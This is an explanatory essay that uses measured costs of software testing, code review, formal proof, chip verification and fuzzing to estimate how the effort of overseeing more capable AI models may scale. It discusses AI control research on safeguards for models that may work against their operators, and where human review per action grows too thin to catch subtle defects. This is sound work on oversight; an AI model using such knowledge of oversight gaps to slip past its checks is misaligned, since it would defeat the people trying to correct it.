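# What software verification costs suggest about overseeing more capable AI models

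## Verification, oversight and how costs grow with size

Software verification means checking that a program does what its specification says. A specification describes what the program should do, precisely enough to check the program against it. Engineers verify a program by running it, reading it, or proving mathematically that it is correct. The effort tends to grow with the program's size, and software engineering has decades of measurements of how fast it grows.

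Overseeing artificial intelligence is a similar job, but there is much less evidence about it. It means checking an AI model or its outputs to decide whether to trust, correct or stop it. One part of it is evaluation, a structured test of a model's abilities or behaviour, usually before or during deployment. People still do most of the work of oversight. *Oversight assistants turning compute into understanding* describes a current practice in which raters label a model's behaviour as good or bad during training, and researchers then run further tests for unwanted behaviour, sometimes with a chatbot's help. There are few measurements of how the hours people spend on oversight grow as models become more capable. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use AI agents, most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled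 studies of artificial tasks, and researchers have only begun to look at how people oversee AI in real settings.

Data on software verification costs cannot simply stand in for data on AI oversight, because whether the two are analogous is the question being tested. A model whose behaviour comes from training has no obvious counterpart to a program's lines of code, or to the specification that a program often has. Each software figure therefore needs a separate argument before it can be used to estimate what overseeing AI will cost.

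### Testing, review and proof

A file compressor makes a convenient example: one program shrinks a file and a second restores it.

To test the pair, an engineer needs the running programs, a set of input files and an oracle, which determines whether an output is correct. Here the oracle is trivial because it only has to compare each restored file with the original. The IEEE Computer Society's *Guide to the Software Engineering Body of Knowledge* (SWEBOK, 2024) describes testing as a check of expected behaviour on a finite set of cases, chosen from a usually infinite number of possible ones. Once someone has chosen the cases, a machine runs them. The result for each case is a pass, a fail or, if the oracle cannot decide, "inconclusive". Passing every case does not establish that the programs will work on other files.

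Oracles are seldom this easy. The guide says an oracle can be a person, and warns that automating one can be difficult and expensive. Testing also usually has to be repeated, since any change to a program may break something that used to work. Regression testing, which re-runs tests after a change to catch such failures, can take so long that teams have to weigh the assurance it gives against the resources it uses.

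In a review, people read the program, or the designs and plans behind it, without running anything. *Chapter 10* of an earlier edition of the SWEBOK guide therefore classes review as a static technique. Reviewers deliver a judgement and a list of problems. They can work without a formal specification, and they may notice that a program solves the wrong problem. But the result depends on who reads and how closely. Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that exposed the private communications of millions of users, went unnoticed through two years of code review, according to *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), by one of the designers of the proof assistant Lean.

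A formal proof guarantees that a program meets a mathematical specification on every input. A person or an AI model writes the proof, and a proof assistant, software such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean, checks every step. The writer's reliability hardly matters because, as Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*, the proof assistant rejects any invalid proof and the writer has to try again. Checking a finished proof takes little work, but finding one can take a great deal. People needed 20 person-years to produce the proof for the 8,700 lines of the seL4 operating-system kernel.

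For the compressor, the specification might state that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. An AI agent proved this for a Lean version of zlib, a widely used compression library, for inputs up to about a gigabyte. But a program that copied every file unchanged would satisfy the same theorem. Someone still has to judge whether the specification captures what users want, which SWEBOK calls validation to distinguish it from verification.

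*Asking the Right Question* (2026) treats proof as a general pattern for AI oversight, in which a person checks the short, readable part of an argument and a formal system checks the long, mechanical part. This is attractive wherever a short specification exists, as it does for a compression library. But nobody has written a specification of "gives honest advice" that a proof assistant could use.

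### The scaling exponent

A power law is a compact way to describe how cost grows with size:

cost = a × size^b

Here a is the cost of checking a system of size 1, and b is the scaling exponent. When size grows by a given factor, b alone determines the factor by which cost grows. A system ten times as large costs ten times as much to check if b = 1, about 12.6 times as much if b = 1.1, and 100 times as much if b = 2. If b is below 1, cost grows more slowly than size.

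| Exponent | Total cost at 10 times the size | Total cost at 1,000 times the size | Cost per unit at 1,000 times the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times | unchanged |
| 1.1 | 12.6 times | about 2,000 times | about 2 times |
| 2 | 100 times | 1,000,000 times | 1,000 times |

A crude estimate of b needs only two systems. It is the logarithm of the ratio of their verification efforts divided by the logarithm of the ratio of their sizes. If one project is ten times the size of another and took twenty times the effort to check, b is about 1.3. The estimate is fragile because any other difference between the projects that affected the effort also changes the estimated exponent.

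Exponential growth eventually far outpaces a power law, though people often call any steep growth "exponential". In a power law, *multiplying* the size by a given number always multiplies the cost by the same factor. In exponential growth, *adding* a fixed amount to the size is enough to multiply the cost by a fixed factor. If the cost of checking doubles with every module that engineers add, going from 10 modules to 20 multiplies it by 1,024, and going from 10 to 100 multiplies it by roughly 10^27. A power law with an exponent of 2 gives factors of 4 and 100 for the same two steps. An organisation can plan for power-law growth, but exponential growth forces it to give up on complete checking quite early.

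Three quantities are easy to confuse. Total cost grows as size^b, while cost per unit, such as the cost of checking one line, grows as size^(b−1). With an exponent of 1.1, a tenfold increase in size makes each line cost about 26% more to check. Checking's share of production cost also depends on the cost of writing. If the costs of writing and checking both grow with an exponent of 1.1, that share stays constant, even though both costs grow faster than size.

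Checking's share of the total cost can also rise when the work of checking stays the same. A project might spend $80 on writing code and $20 on checking it. If AI cuts the cost of writing to $8, checking goes from 20% of the total to 71%. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts a stronger version of this, in which computing power drives down the cost of automating a task while slow feedback and scarce expertise drive up the cost of verifying it. In that model, the gap between the two costs creates an incentive to deploy without checking.

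### Four ways in which capability adds to the load

A more capable model can produce more work in the same time. In *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), an economic model, the volume of AI outputs grows while human capacity to check them is fixed in the short run. Suppose reviewers have 100 hours and each output takes one hour to check. They can check everything at 100 outputs, but only a tenth at 1,000. If machines can do half of the checking, the checked share at 1,000 outputs rises to 55%. The model describes a limit on checking capacity, not whether AI outputs are worse than human ones. The relevant software data comes from code review, where companies record the number of changes submitted and the time spent reviewing each one.

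Individual outputs can grow too. Early in 2026, Anthropic used parallel AI agents to build a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000, and *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* notes that no one was formally verifying it. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on knowledge discovery by AI, models the cost of verifying an output as a function of its length, with an exponent that allows the cost to grow faster than the length. That exponent is an assumption, so measured values have to come from records of total effort in software projects of different sizes and from the effort people have spent on proofs.

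People also use more capable models in a wider range of situations. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that because developers build AI agents to be flexible, nobody can list all their possible action sequences and failures beforehand. The paper adds that testing behaviour over many steps costs substantially more than testing single replies, so much more that most deployers cannot afford reliable coverage. Testers of ordinary software face a similar difficulty, because the number of possible combinations of settings grows exponentially. Ten on-off settings give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give more than a million. Testers can instead use pair-wise testing, which covers every combination of values for each pair of settings. The number of combinations to cover is then 180 for ten settings and 760 for twenty, close to a power law with an exponent of 2, but testers may miss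 a failure that needs three settings at once.

Finally, people tend to give a more capable model tasks in which mistakes do more harm, so they tolerate fewer mistakes. Software engineers likewise respond to higher risk with more thorough inspections or more formal analysis. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who delegates a task and then chooses a level of checking, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Under one of its example cost functions, s + s²/2, going from no checking to the halfway level costs 0.625, and going from there to full checking costs 0.875. Each error caught adds the cost of redoing the task. The matching software data concerns reliability testing, in which engineers use test runs that imitate real use to estimate how often a system will fail.

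These loads multiply. If a model produces twice as many outputs, each ten times as long, and the checking for each output grows with its length to the power of 1.1, the total checking increases to about 25 times as much, even if the range of situations and the tolerated failure rate stay the same. An exponent from one body of software data covers only one of these four loads, the length of each output.

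### Human time per action

Researchers have often framed the oversight of advanced AI as a question of whether people can do it at all. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills needed for a task. Cost data is of limited use under that framing, because more spending would not help people understand something that is beyond their ability.

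Buck Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that the more central case is one in which AI systems take a great many actions, and people could eventually understand any one of them, but the time this would take is prohibitive. Overseers therefore have to limit the time they spend on each action, and that limit determines how subtle a problem they can catch. For example, if ten reviewers each work 40 hours a week, they can spend 24 minutes on each of 1,000 actions a week, or about 14 seconds on each of 100,000. On this view, scalable oversight aims to get better oversight for the same human time, or the same oversight for less. One approach is to have models supervise other models, and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* estimates how likely that is to succeed for a given gap in capability.

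The discussion under the post gives the example of an agent that writes code, tests it and submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to a code base. A reviewer has to rate the change and decide whether it adds a vulnerability, which requires some understanding of the surrounding code, the agent's tests and the purpose of the change. Humans can do all of this, but it takes time.

Shlegeris concedes that some actions could be so subtle that overseeing them would use up an AI project's whole budget, which makes "too expensive" the same as "impossible" for those actions. The argument is about early transformative models that are not much smarter than people, which Shlegeris expects to pose much of the risk. It seems implausible that a project would miss a dangerous action by such a model if it spent its whole budget examining that action, but this is quite plausible with a realistic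 budget per action. That budget isn't fixed, since developers could afford to spend much more on each human judgement if larger models learn from fewer of them. Delay also matters, because agents may sit idle while they wait for a verdict, even if reviewers deliver many verdicts a week.

If this is right, software costs are at least the right kind of evidence. But counting the hours spent on review doesn't show how well that review detects defects. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people as they oversaw AI agents. The participants ran tests and looked over what the agents had made, but none of this turned up the evidence needed to reveal a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed flat from task to task, while their success at finding defects varied a great deal. A cost curve for oversight therefore means little unless it holds the quality of the checking fixed.

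### Verification burden

Proof largely avoids that difficulty, because a proof assistant either accepts a proof or rejects it. Quinn Dougherty, a proof engineer who works on formal methods for AI safety, has proposed a measure that relies on this, called verification burden. It is the cost of proving a piece of software correct divided by the cost of writing it with minimal quality checks. If an AI agent uses 100 tokens (the units of text used to measure a language model's work) to write a program and 1,000 to prove it correct, the burden is 10. Both costs could also be measured in dollars or working time, as long as they use the same unit.

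Dougherty is interested in how much proofs cost relative to code because of AI control, a field that designs safeguards for models that may be working against their operators. Control research usually assumes that the defenders have less computing power than the untrusted model. If proofs cost many times what the code costs, a plan that relies on them may need more resources than the defenders have. Proof could be the most efficient reliable way to make a system safe if that ratio is low, but if it is high, proof makes sense only for small critical components.

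Dougherty therefore asks researchers who use AI to prove programs correct to publish the writing cost, the proof cost including failed attempts, the ratio of the two, and how much that ratio varies across tasks, along with the model and tools used. Dougherty expects the ratio to vary by a factor of roughly 3 to 10 within one application area and 10 to 100 between areas, but has measured it only on toy problems. A ratio measured at a single program size also gives no scaling exponent. If the ratio stays at 10 as programs grow, proving and writing have the same exponent, but the ratio doesn't show what that exponent is. A proof may also need repair whenever the program changes, so the cost of the first proof can understate the lifetime cost.

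*LARK* (2026) comes close to this kind of reporting. It describes a system in which AI models write Lean proofs about small programs for graphics processors, and it reports the tokens used at each stage of verification. On its first level of tasks, the two proofs that a program matches its specification took 95 to 99% of the tokens in a typical run. But those runs started from existing programs, so they give the numerator of Dougherty's ratio but not the tokens used to write the programs.

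## Total effort in larger software and chip projects

The longest-running records of effort in software engineering cover whole projects and don't separate writing from checking. They record how many months people worked on each program and how long the program was, which is enough to estimate an exponent for how effort scales with length. For AI oversight, these records are relevant to how much extra work longer outputs create.

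### The COCOMO II formula

COCOMO II, whose name is short for Constructive Cost Model, predicts a project's effort from its size. Barry Boehm published the original model in 1981, and a group under Boehm at the University of Southern California later refitted it to data from 161 projects. The formula in the USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000) is

effort = A × size^E × EM1 × EM2 × … × EM17

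Effort is in person-months of 152 working hours, and size is in thousands of lines of source code. A is 2.94, roughly the number of person-months that a thousand lines would take in an average project. The 17 effort multipliers (EM) adjust for factors such as the programmers' ability and the complexity of the product. They raise or lower effort by the same proportion at every size, so they do not change the exponent E.

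The exponent has its own formula:

E = 0.91 + 0.01 × (sum of five scale factors)

An estimator rates the project on each factor, from very low to extra high, and looks up the number for that rating. The best rating always contributes zero.

| Scale factor | What the estimator rates | Nominal rating | Worst rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedentedness | Similarity to earlier products | 3.72 | 6.20 |
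| Flexibility | Freedom to depart from fixed requirements | 3.04 | 5.07 |
| Risk resolution | How much design and risk work comes early | 4.24 | 7.07 |
| Team cohesion | How well the people involved cooperate | 3.29 | 5.48 |
| Process maturity | How disciplined the organisation's methods are | 4.68 | 7.80 |
| Sum | | 18.97 | 31.62 |
| Resulting E | | 1.10 | 1.23 |

For a project with nominal ratings throughout, the formula gives 2.94 × 100^1.10, or about 466 person-months, at 100,000 lines. At a million lines it gives about 5,870. The exponent of 1.1 therefore raises the effort per line by 26%, from about 42 minutes of work to about 53. The same tenfold growth reduces the effort per line by 19% with the best ratings on all five factors and raises it by 68% with the worst.

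The manual gives two main reasons why cost per line tends to rise as projects grow. Larger projects have more people who need to talk to one another, and every new part needs interfaces with the existing parts, which someone has to design, maintain and test. If everyone had to talk to everyone else, the overhead would be severe, since ten people form 45 pairs and twenty form 190. An exponent of 1.10 suggests that organisations avoid most of this overhead, presumably by dividing the work so that few pairs need to talk.

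The formula accounts for higher stakes with a multiplier for required reliability, which ranges from 0.82 for software whose failure would be a slight inconvenience to 1.26 for software whose failure would put lives at risk. Everything else equal, life-critical software costs about 54% more than software with the lowest reliability requirement, which is a small increase given how much more harm its failure could do.

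The exponent is less certain than its two decimal places suggest. In the group's 1997 calibration, it was 1.15 with nominal ratings and 1.01 even with the best ratings, so a larger project always took more effort per line. The 2000 calibration lowered both figures enough that a larger project could take less effort per line. The manual's introductory example still sets E to 1.15 for an average large project, which raises the estimated effort for the 100,000-line program by about a quarter compared with nominal ratings. The manual also recommends that each organisation refit at least A to its own records.

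### Do larger projects really cost more per line?

Many practitioners have no doubt that effort grows faster than project size. Kelly, in *Software has diseconomies of scale*, contrasts software with milk, which is cheaper per pint in a four-pint carton because the shop's fixed costs are the same for one pint as for four. Researchers have often found the opposite. Jørgensen and Kitchenham, in *Interpretation Problems Related to the Use of Regression Models*, note that many studies report productivity rising with project size, which means the exponent relating effort to size is below 1. They argue that much of the conflict comes from violations of the assumptions behind the regressions.

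One of these problems is that the fitted exponent depends on whether a researcher predicts effort from size or size from effort. Suppose that size and effort, both on logarithmic scales, vary equally widely across a set of projects and have a correlation of 0.9. A researcher who predicts effort from size will find that effort grows as size^0.9, so large projects seem to take less effort per line. A researcher who predicts size from effort will find that size grows as effort^0.9, which rearranges to effort growing as size^1.11, so the same projects seem to take more effort per line. Ordinary regression treats the predicting variable as exact and assigns all the scatter to the other one, which flattens the slope in either direction. Fitting such equations has been "something of a rite of passage" for researchers for 40 years, according to Shape of Code's *Uncertainty in data causes inconsistent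 models to be fitted* (2016), a blog post on this inconsistency.

Recorded sizes are rough. COCOMO II counts logical statements, leaves out most test code and excludes third-party libraries, and another organisation may do none of this. Some projects record function points, which measure what a program does by counting its inputs, outputs and files. To convert these to lines of code, the USC Center for Software Engineering uses a table from Capers Jones, a consultant on software measurement, in which 1,000 function points correspond to 128,000 lines of C or 53,000 lines of Java. If random counting errors make up a tenth of the variation in recorded sizes (again on a logarithmic scale), a true exponent of 1.1 will come out as 0.99, and the data will not show that effort grows faster than size.

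Studies of cost overruns have a related flaw. Jørgensen, Halkjelsvik and Kitchenham, in *How Does Project Size Affect Cost Estimation Error?*, compared studies that measure a project's size by its actual cost with studies that use its estimated cost. Overruns grow with size in the first group and shrink or stay level in the second. Part of the pattern is a statistical artefact, because a project that overruns has a higher actual cost and so counts as larger.

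Most datasets also contain few large projects, so a handful of them can change the slope of the fitted line. Cancelled projects are left out because COCOMO II counts effort up to the acceptance of the finished software, which leaves them with no total to record. If large projects are cancelled more often, and the most troubled ones are cancelled first, the remaining data will show effort rising less with size than it really does. Staffing can bias the result in the same direction. The model's multiplier for analysts' ability runs from 0.71 for the best to 1.42 for the weakest, so a company that puts its best analysts on its largest project could mask much of the extra effort that size requires.

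A single exponent may be the wrong description. Banker and Kemerer (1989), in *Scale Economies in New Software Development*, tried to reconcile the two camps with a model that allows increasing returns to scale at some project sizes and decreasing returns at others. This fits the remark in the COCOMO II manual that small projects often gain from growth because they spread the fixed cost of setting up tools and standards over more work. But Comstock, Jiang and Davies, in *Economies and Diseconomies of Scale in Software Development*, later found there was still no consensus on whether economies or diseconomies of scale exist in general.

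The data supports an exponent around 1 but doesn't settle whether it is above or below. This hardly matters for a tenfold increase in size, but over a thousandfold increase, an exponent of 0.9 halves the effort per line, while 1.1 doubles it. In either case, effort grows much more slowly than the size of formal proofs, which grows roughly quadratically. If checking longer AI outputs scaled like building longer programs, the effort would grow roughly in proportion to length, and the number of outputs would be a greater concern for a developer.

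### How much of the effort is testing

That inference needs the cost of checking to grow like the cost of everything else, and COCOMO II's total also includes design, coding, management and manuals. The manual does break the total down by phase. Its percentages for integration and testing, the phase in which engineers assemble the parts and test the whole, rise with size:

| Exponent E | 2,000 lines | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 | 512,000 |
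|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 16% | 19% | 22% | 25% | no figure |
| 1.12 | 19% | 22% | 25% | 28% | 31% |
| 1.20 | 22% | 25% | 28% | 31% | 34% |

In the middle row, program size grows 256-fold, total effort about 500-fold, and integration and testing effort about 810-fold. Integration and testing effort therefore scales with program size to the power of about 1.21, compared with 1.12 for total effort.

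These percentages deserve less trust than the effort formula. The USC Center for Software Engineering took them from Boehm's 1981 book and calls them provisional because it had too little data on phases to recalibrate them. In every row, the testing share also rises by exactly three points with each fourfold increase in size, which is too regular for raw measurements. The testing phase leaves out unit testing, in which programmers test each small piece as they write it. Coding and unit testing together fall from 37% to 29% of the effort in the middle row, so some of the apparent growth in testing may be work that moved from single pieces to the connections between them. For projects that build and integrate in repeated rounds, the manual gives one set of percentages for all sizes, with about a fifth of total effort going to assessment.

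None of this supports the common claim that testing takes half the budget. An early version of that claim comes from Fred Brooks, who managed IBM's OS/360 project and in 1975 advised planners to reserve half the *schedule* for testing. His advice was based on experience, and it concerned calendar time, not cost. Jones has a rule of thumb that the number of test cases is about the number of function points raised to the power 1.2. A project that grew from 1,000 to 10,000 function points would then go from about 4,000 test cases to 63,000. The rule is useful for a first estimate, but it gives the number of test cases, not the hours of work. Machines run the tests, and the volume of test runs follows a different pattern of growth.

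Direct data on test effort would be better, and a paper by Cibir and Ayyildiz has some for defence projects. Shape of Code's *Remotivating data analysed for another purpose* (2025) uses that paper to illustrate how much the fitted model depends on the analyst's purpose. A manager forecasting the next project and a researcher trying to understand the process can end up with different equations.

### Chip verification

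Chip designers have a stronger reason than programmers to check their work before release. A software team can often send out a fix within days, but a chip team that finds a serious fault after manufacture has to change the design and make the chip again, which the industry calls a respin. Siemens EDA, which sells verification tools, has surveyed the industry about verification since 2007 and commissions the Wilson Research Group to run the survey. The latest edition, the *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), has 604 participants, of whom 320 work on custom chips and 284 on FPGAs, which are chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

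Verification took roughly half of project time in 2026. For custom chips, the average was 49% in 2007 and 56% in both 2010 and 2012, according to *Part 5*, Harry Foster's post for Siemens EDA on the 2012 survey. So the share has changed little in almost two decades, while chips have grown enormously. Projects vary widely, and some spend over 80% of their time on verification. Foster, the company's chief scientist for verification, attributes much of the variation to reuse, because teams that assemble already verified blocks spend much less time on verification than teams that design new ones.

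A common claim in the chip industry, similar to "half the budget" for software, is that verification takes 70% of a project's effort. Foster found no credible source for this figure, and avoided asking engineers for it directly because they had all read it so often that they would repeat it. In Siemens EDA's *Part 6*, Foster declined to estimate total effort even with the survey data.

Judging by the staffing figures, verification may take a larger share of working hours than of project time. Siemens EDA's *Part 8* summarises the 2022 survey, in which projects had on average one verification engineer for every design engineer at peak staffing, and processor projects often had five. Design engineers also spent 49% of their time on verification. If verification engineers do only verification, it takes about three-quarters of the average project's engineering hours at the peak, so the folk figure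 may be roughly right. But this is a rough calculation, and peak staffing is a poor guide to a whole project.

Between 2007 and 2022, demand for verification engineers grew by 6.2% a year, to about 2.5 times its 2007 level, while demand for design engineers grew by 2.7% a year, to about 1.5 times. Most of the shift in the ratio between them came in the first five years, when the number of verification engineers on a project rose by 75% and the number of designers changed little. By 2012 the ratio had reached one to one, and it has stayed near there since.

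Siemens EDA notes that chips kept growing at the pace of Moore's Law over those five years. If that means doubling every two years, chips became about 5.7 times as large while verification teams became 1.75 times as large, which implies an exponent of about 0.3. This isn't comparable to COCOMO II's 1.10, because the COCOMO II figure compares projects of different sizes, while the chip figure follows an industry whose tools improved every year and whose teams reused more finished blocks. Anyone forecasting the cost of AI oversight has to decide which kind of exponent to use, since oversight tools will improve too.

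For a long time, the extra staff and better tools were enough to keep first-silicon success, the share of projects whose first manufactured chip needs no respin, at about 30%. Foster's *2020 Wilson Research Group functional verification study* (2020) put it at 32%. It then fell to 24% and, in the 2024 survey, to 14%, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*. Over the same period, the share of projects behind schedule rose from about two-thirds to 75%. The latest edition, Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), reports first-silicon success of 5%.

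The share of time teams spent on verification stayed near half throughout, so a company that tracked only that share would have seen nothing wrong. An AI developer that commits a fixed percentage of its budget to oversight could miss a problem in the same way.

It is harder to judge how much of the fall is real. In 2024, the survey switched from recruiting through industry mailing lists to using a provider that screens participants for relevant experience. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) warns against exact comparisons between results from before and after the switch. Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) appears to conflict with this account, because it still describes recruitment from industry lists. The 14% and 5% figures both come from after the switch, so comparing them is safer, though 5% of 320 people is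 only 16. The 2026 participants also included an especially large number who work on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to verify.

A respin does not always mean that verification failed. Semiconductor Engineering's *ASIC/IC Trends With A Focus On Factors Of Silicon Success* shows that between 2012 and 2018, respins due to functional and clocking flaws became less common, while timing, power and analogue problems pushed first-silicon success down. Some large chipmakers now plan for as many as four respins. Inexperience may also have contributed to the 2024 decline in first-silicon success. According to Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, the decline was steepest among carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that used to buy chips and have begun to design their own. Foster attributes the decline to a change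 in the nature of the complexity. In Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), the typical hard failure occurs when every block passes its checks but the product still fails, because of an interaction between hardware, software and power management that no team was responsible for. The survey cannot show that this change caused the decline. If it did, chip size was never the right variable to plot verification costs against, and the length of an AI agent's output may be an equally poor one.

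AI tools have so far not reversed the trend. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that 82.8% of participants in the 2026 survey said they used AI in verification beyond trials, but only 9.0% described it as broadly integrated. The most common use of AI is debugging, which has long taken the largest share of verification engineers' time.

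## Testing: repeated runs, rare faults and failure rates

The exponent near 1 for project effort is a poor guide to how the workload of test machines grows, which depends heavily on the purpose of the tests. Engineers run regression tests after changes, search for unknown faults, and run finished systems for long periods to show that they rarely fail.

### Re-running tests after every change

Suppose a company has 1,000 tests and makes 100 changes a day. Running every test on every change takes 100,000 runs a day. If both numbers double, it takes 400,000. If both grow linearly over time, daily runs grow with the square of time, even though each test takes no more computing than before.

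*Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing* (Memon, Gao and colleagues, 2017) describes a test system for more than 13,000 projects, most of them in one shared code base of 2 billion lines. Google tried to test each change separately, but the demand for computing grew quadratically because the rate of changes and the number of tests were both growing roughly linearly. The exponent of 2 comes from multiplying these two trends, not from fitting a curve to computing bills.

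Micco reports in *Advances in Continuous Integration Testing @Google* that Google had 4.2 million tests and ran them 150 million times a day, about 35 runs per test. Memon and colleagues studied a month in early 2016 when people and automated tools submitted more than 500,000 changes, or about 17,000 a day. Running every test on every change would have taken about 70 billion runs a day, more than 450 times the actual number.

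Google closed part of this gap by testing changes in batches. Its system collects the changes made since the last round and tests them together, typically every 45 minutes at busy times. The number of rounds depends on the available machines, so the daily total no longer grows with the number of changes. But developers wait longer for results, up to nine hours in bad cases, and when a test fails, any change in the batch could be the cause.

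Test selection closes more of the gap. Each package in Google's code has a file that lists the other packages it needs. The system follows these links backwards from a changed file to find every test that depends on it, directly or indirectly, and runs only those. One change can still affect as many as 1.6 million tests.

Memon and colleagues therefore asked whether tests many links away from a change ever catch anything. Of 5.5 million test targets (a target can bundle several tests), only 1.23% revealed a breakage or a fix during the month, and almost all of those were within ten links of the changed code. In a simulation, running only the targets within ten links cut computing by 42%, and a limit of six links cut it by 55%, with no breakage or fix missed in either case. But these are one-off savings, and if demand is quadratic, growth of about half in both the number of tests and the rate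 of changes would cancel the 55% saving.

Demand has kept growing. *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction* (Kondareddy, Azad and colleagues, 2025) reports that it would rise by a double-digit percentage every year if Google did nothing to restrain it. That growth is exponential over time, but demand could still be proportional to the square of the company's size. If tests and changes each increase by 5% a year, the number of runs increases by just over 10%.

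An AI developer faces the same multiplication when it tests every new version of a model with a suite that grows as people discover new kinds of failure. It can batch versions, for instance by testing only every tenth one, but it cannot select tests by dependency, because further training can alter any behaviour. Statistical signals might partly replace the dependency links. At Google, files that developers changed often, or that three or more people had recently edited, were more likely to be involved in breakages. Past failures are less reliable signals than they seem, because about 40% of the test targets that had both passed and failed were "flaky", meaning that they could give different results on the same code. Tests of language models are often flaky too, since a model can answer the same question differently each time.

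Machines do most of the extra work created by the quadratic growth in testing. Almost all of Google's testing is automated and 99% of runs pass, so people need to look at only a small fraction of the results.

### Searching for unknown faults

Fuzzing is a way of finding faults by feeding a program huge numbers of randomly generated inputs and watching for crashes. The oracle is cheap, since a crash is nearly always a fault. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how the number of discoveries grows with computing power. They ran two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on almost 300 open-source programs for a total of more than four years of processor time:

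| Programs | Fuzzer | Length of each run | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 263 from Google's OSS-Fuzz service | LibFuzzer | 6 hours | 4 |
| 25 with known vulnerabilities | LibFuzzer | 6 hours | 20 |
| 6 other open-source programs | AFL | 96 hours (90 days for one program) | 10 |

Across the 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, each doubling of the number of machines exposed roughly one more vulnerability in the same time, so finding linearly more vulnerabilities takes exponentially more machines. Finding the same vulnerabilities faster takes far fewer extra machines, since twice the machines halve the time. On average, 512 machines took under a minute to expose what one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes.

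Böhme and Falk simulated the 512 machines, rather than running them, by dividing the times in their recordings, so the result about speed follows from the method. The result about new vulnerabilities reflects a pattern they did observe, in which discoveries become rarer as a run goes on and each new one takes about twice as long as the last. The simulation assumes that all machines share their progress instantly, so real machines would do worse.

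The explanation lies in how unevenly faults are spread. If a random input triggers fault *i* with probability p_i, the expected number of faults found after n inputs is

S(n) = sum over all faults of [1 − (1 − p_i)^n]

Each fault tends to turn up after about 1/p_i inputs. Suppose one fault needs about 1,000 inputs, the next 2,000, the next 4,000 and so on. Every doubling of the inputs then exposes about one more fault. Böhme and Falk simulated faults with probabilities spread like this and got curves close to the measured ones. They point out that the number of inputs needed doesn't grow exponentially if all faults are equally likely to turn up, or if only one is left.

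Only three of the six programs in the last group followed the pattern. In the other three, even exponentially more machines did not produce a linear increase in discoveries. In one of the six, an XML library, the share of code that the fuzzer reached rose unexpectedly late in the run. A 90-day run showed two phases, each with its own steady slope, so the effort needed for the next discovery can also fall for a while.

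Attackers also need many more machines to find a few more bugs. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google's 25,000 machines have stopped finding bugs, so it switches to 2.5 million and finds and fixes five more critical ones. An attacker running the same fuzzer on 250 million machines could then expect to find at most five more.

Several security practitioners replied that the difficulty of finding a fault depends on the tool, and one noted that a fuzzer that knows the input format can cover more code with a fraction of the computing. That is true, but a better tool can either reduce the computing needed for all faults by the same factor or make rare faults easier to find relative to common ones. If each doubling of computing exposes one more fault, a tool of the first kind that is 1,000 times as efficient finds about ten extra faults, and each fault after that still takes twice as much computing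 as the one before. Only the second kind changes that growth rate. For example, random inputs will almost never match a check for one particular eight-byte value, but anyone who reads the source code can see the value immediately.

### Did AI change the growth rate?

Language models can read source code, so they might change the growth rate as well as the starting cost. They have already increased the number of flaws found. By mid-November, more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

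The most detailed public numbers come from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026. As Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains, partner organisations use Anthropic's Mythos model to look for flaws in critical software, while Anthropic reports some findings to open-source projects itself and tracks them in a public ledger. Two analyses for VulnCheck, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), show how the figures changed over two months:

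| | Early September 2026 | Early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Findings made public in the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

Findings arrived at about 5,200 a month up to September and 5,900 a month afterwards, whereas a search that needed twice as much work for each new finding would have stalled long before then. This is weak evidence against Böhme and Falk, because their result concerns a *fixed* set of programs. The first few faults in any program that nobody has searched thoroughly take little effort to find, so an organisation can keep up a steady pace by moving on to new programs. By late November, Anthropic had identified vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*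 (2026). Donaldson (2026), who moved from formal proof to fuzzing, makes the related point that the number of bugs found depends as much on how reliable the target already is as on how clever the search is.

There is better evidence that the starting cost is now low. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, Lu and Chen (2026) gave four AI agents, each in five configurations, the same ten tasks. Each task was a real project with a known flaw, and the agents received an entry point but no description of the flaw. The total cost of the ten tasks ranged from $8.58 to $58.22, depending on the configuration. The cheapest configuration produced a crash in every task, at less than a dollar per crash, while the most expensive did so in only two. Each configuration attempted each task only once, so the ranking could change in a repeat.

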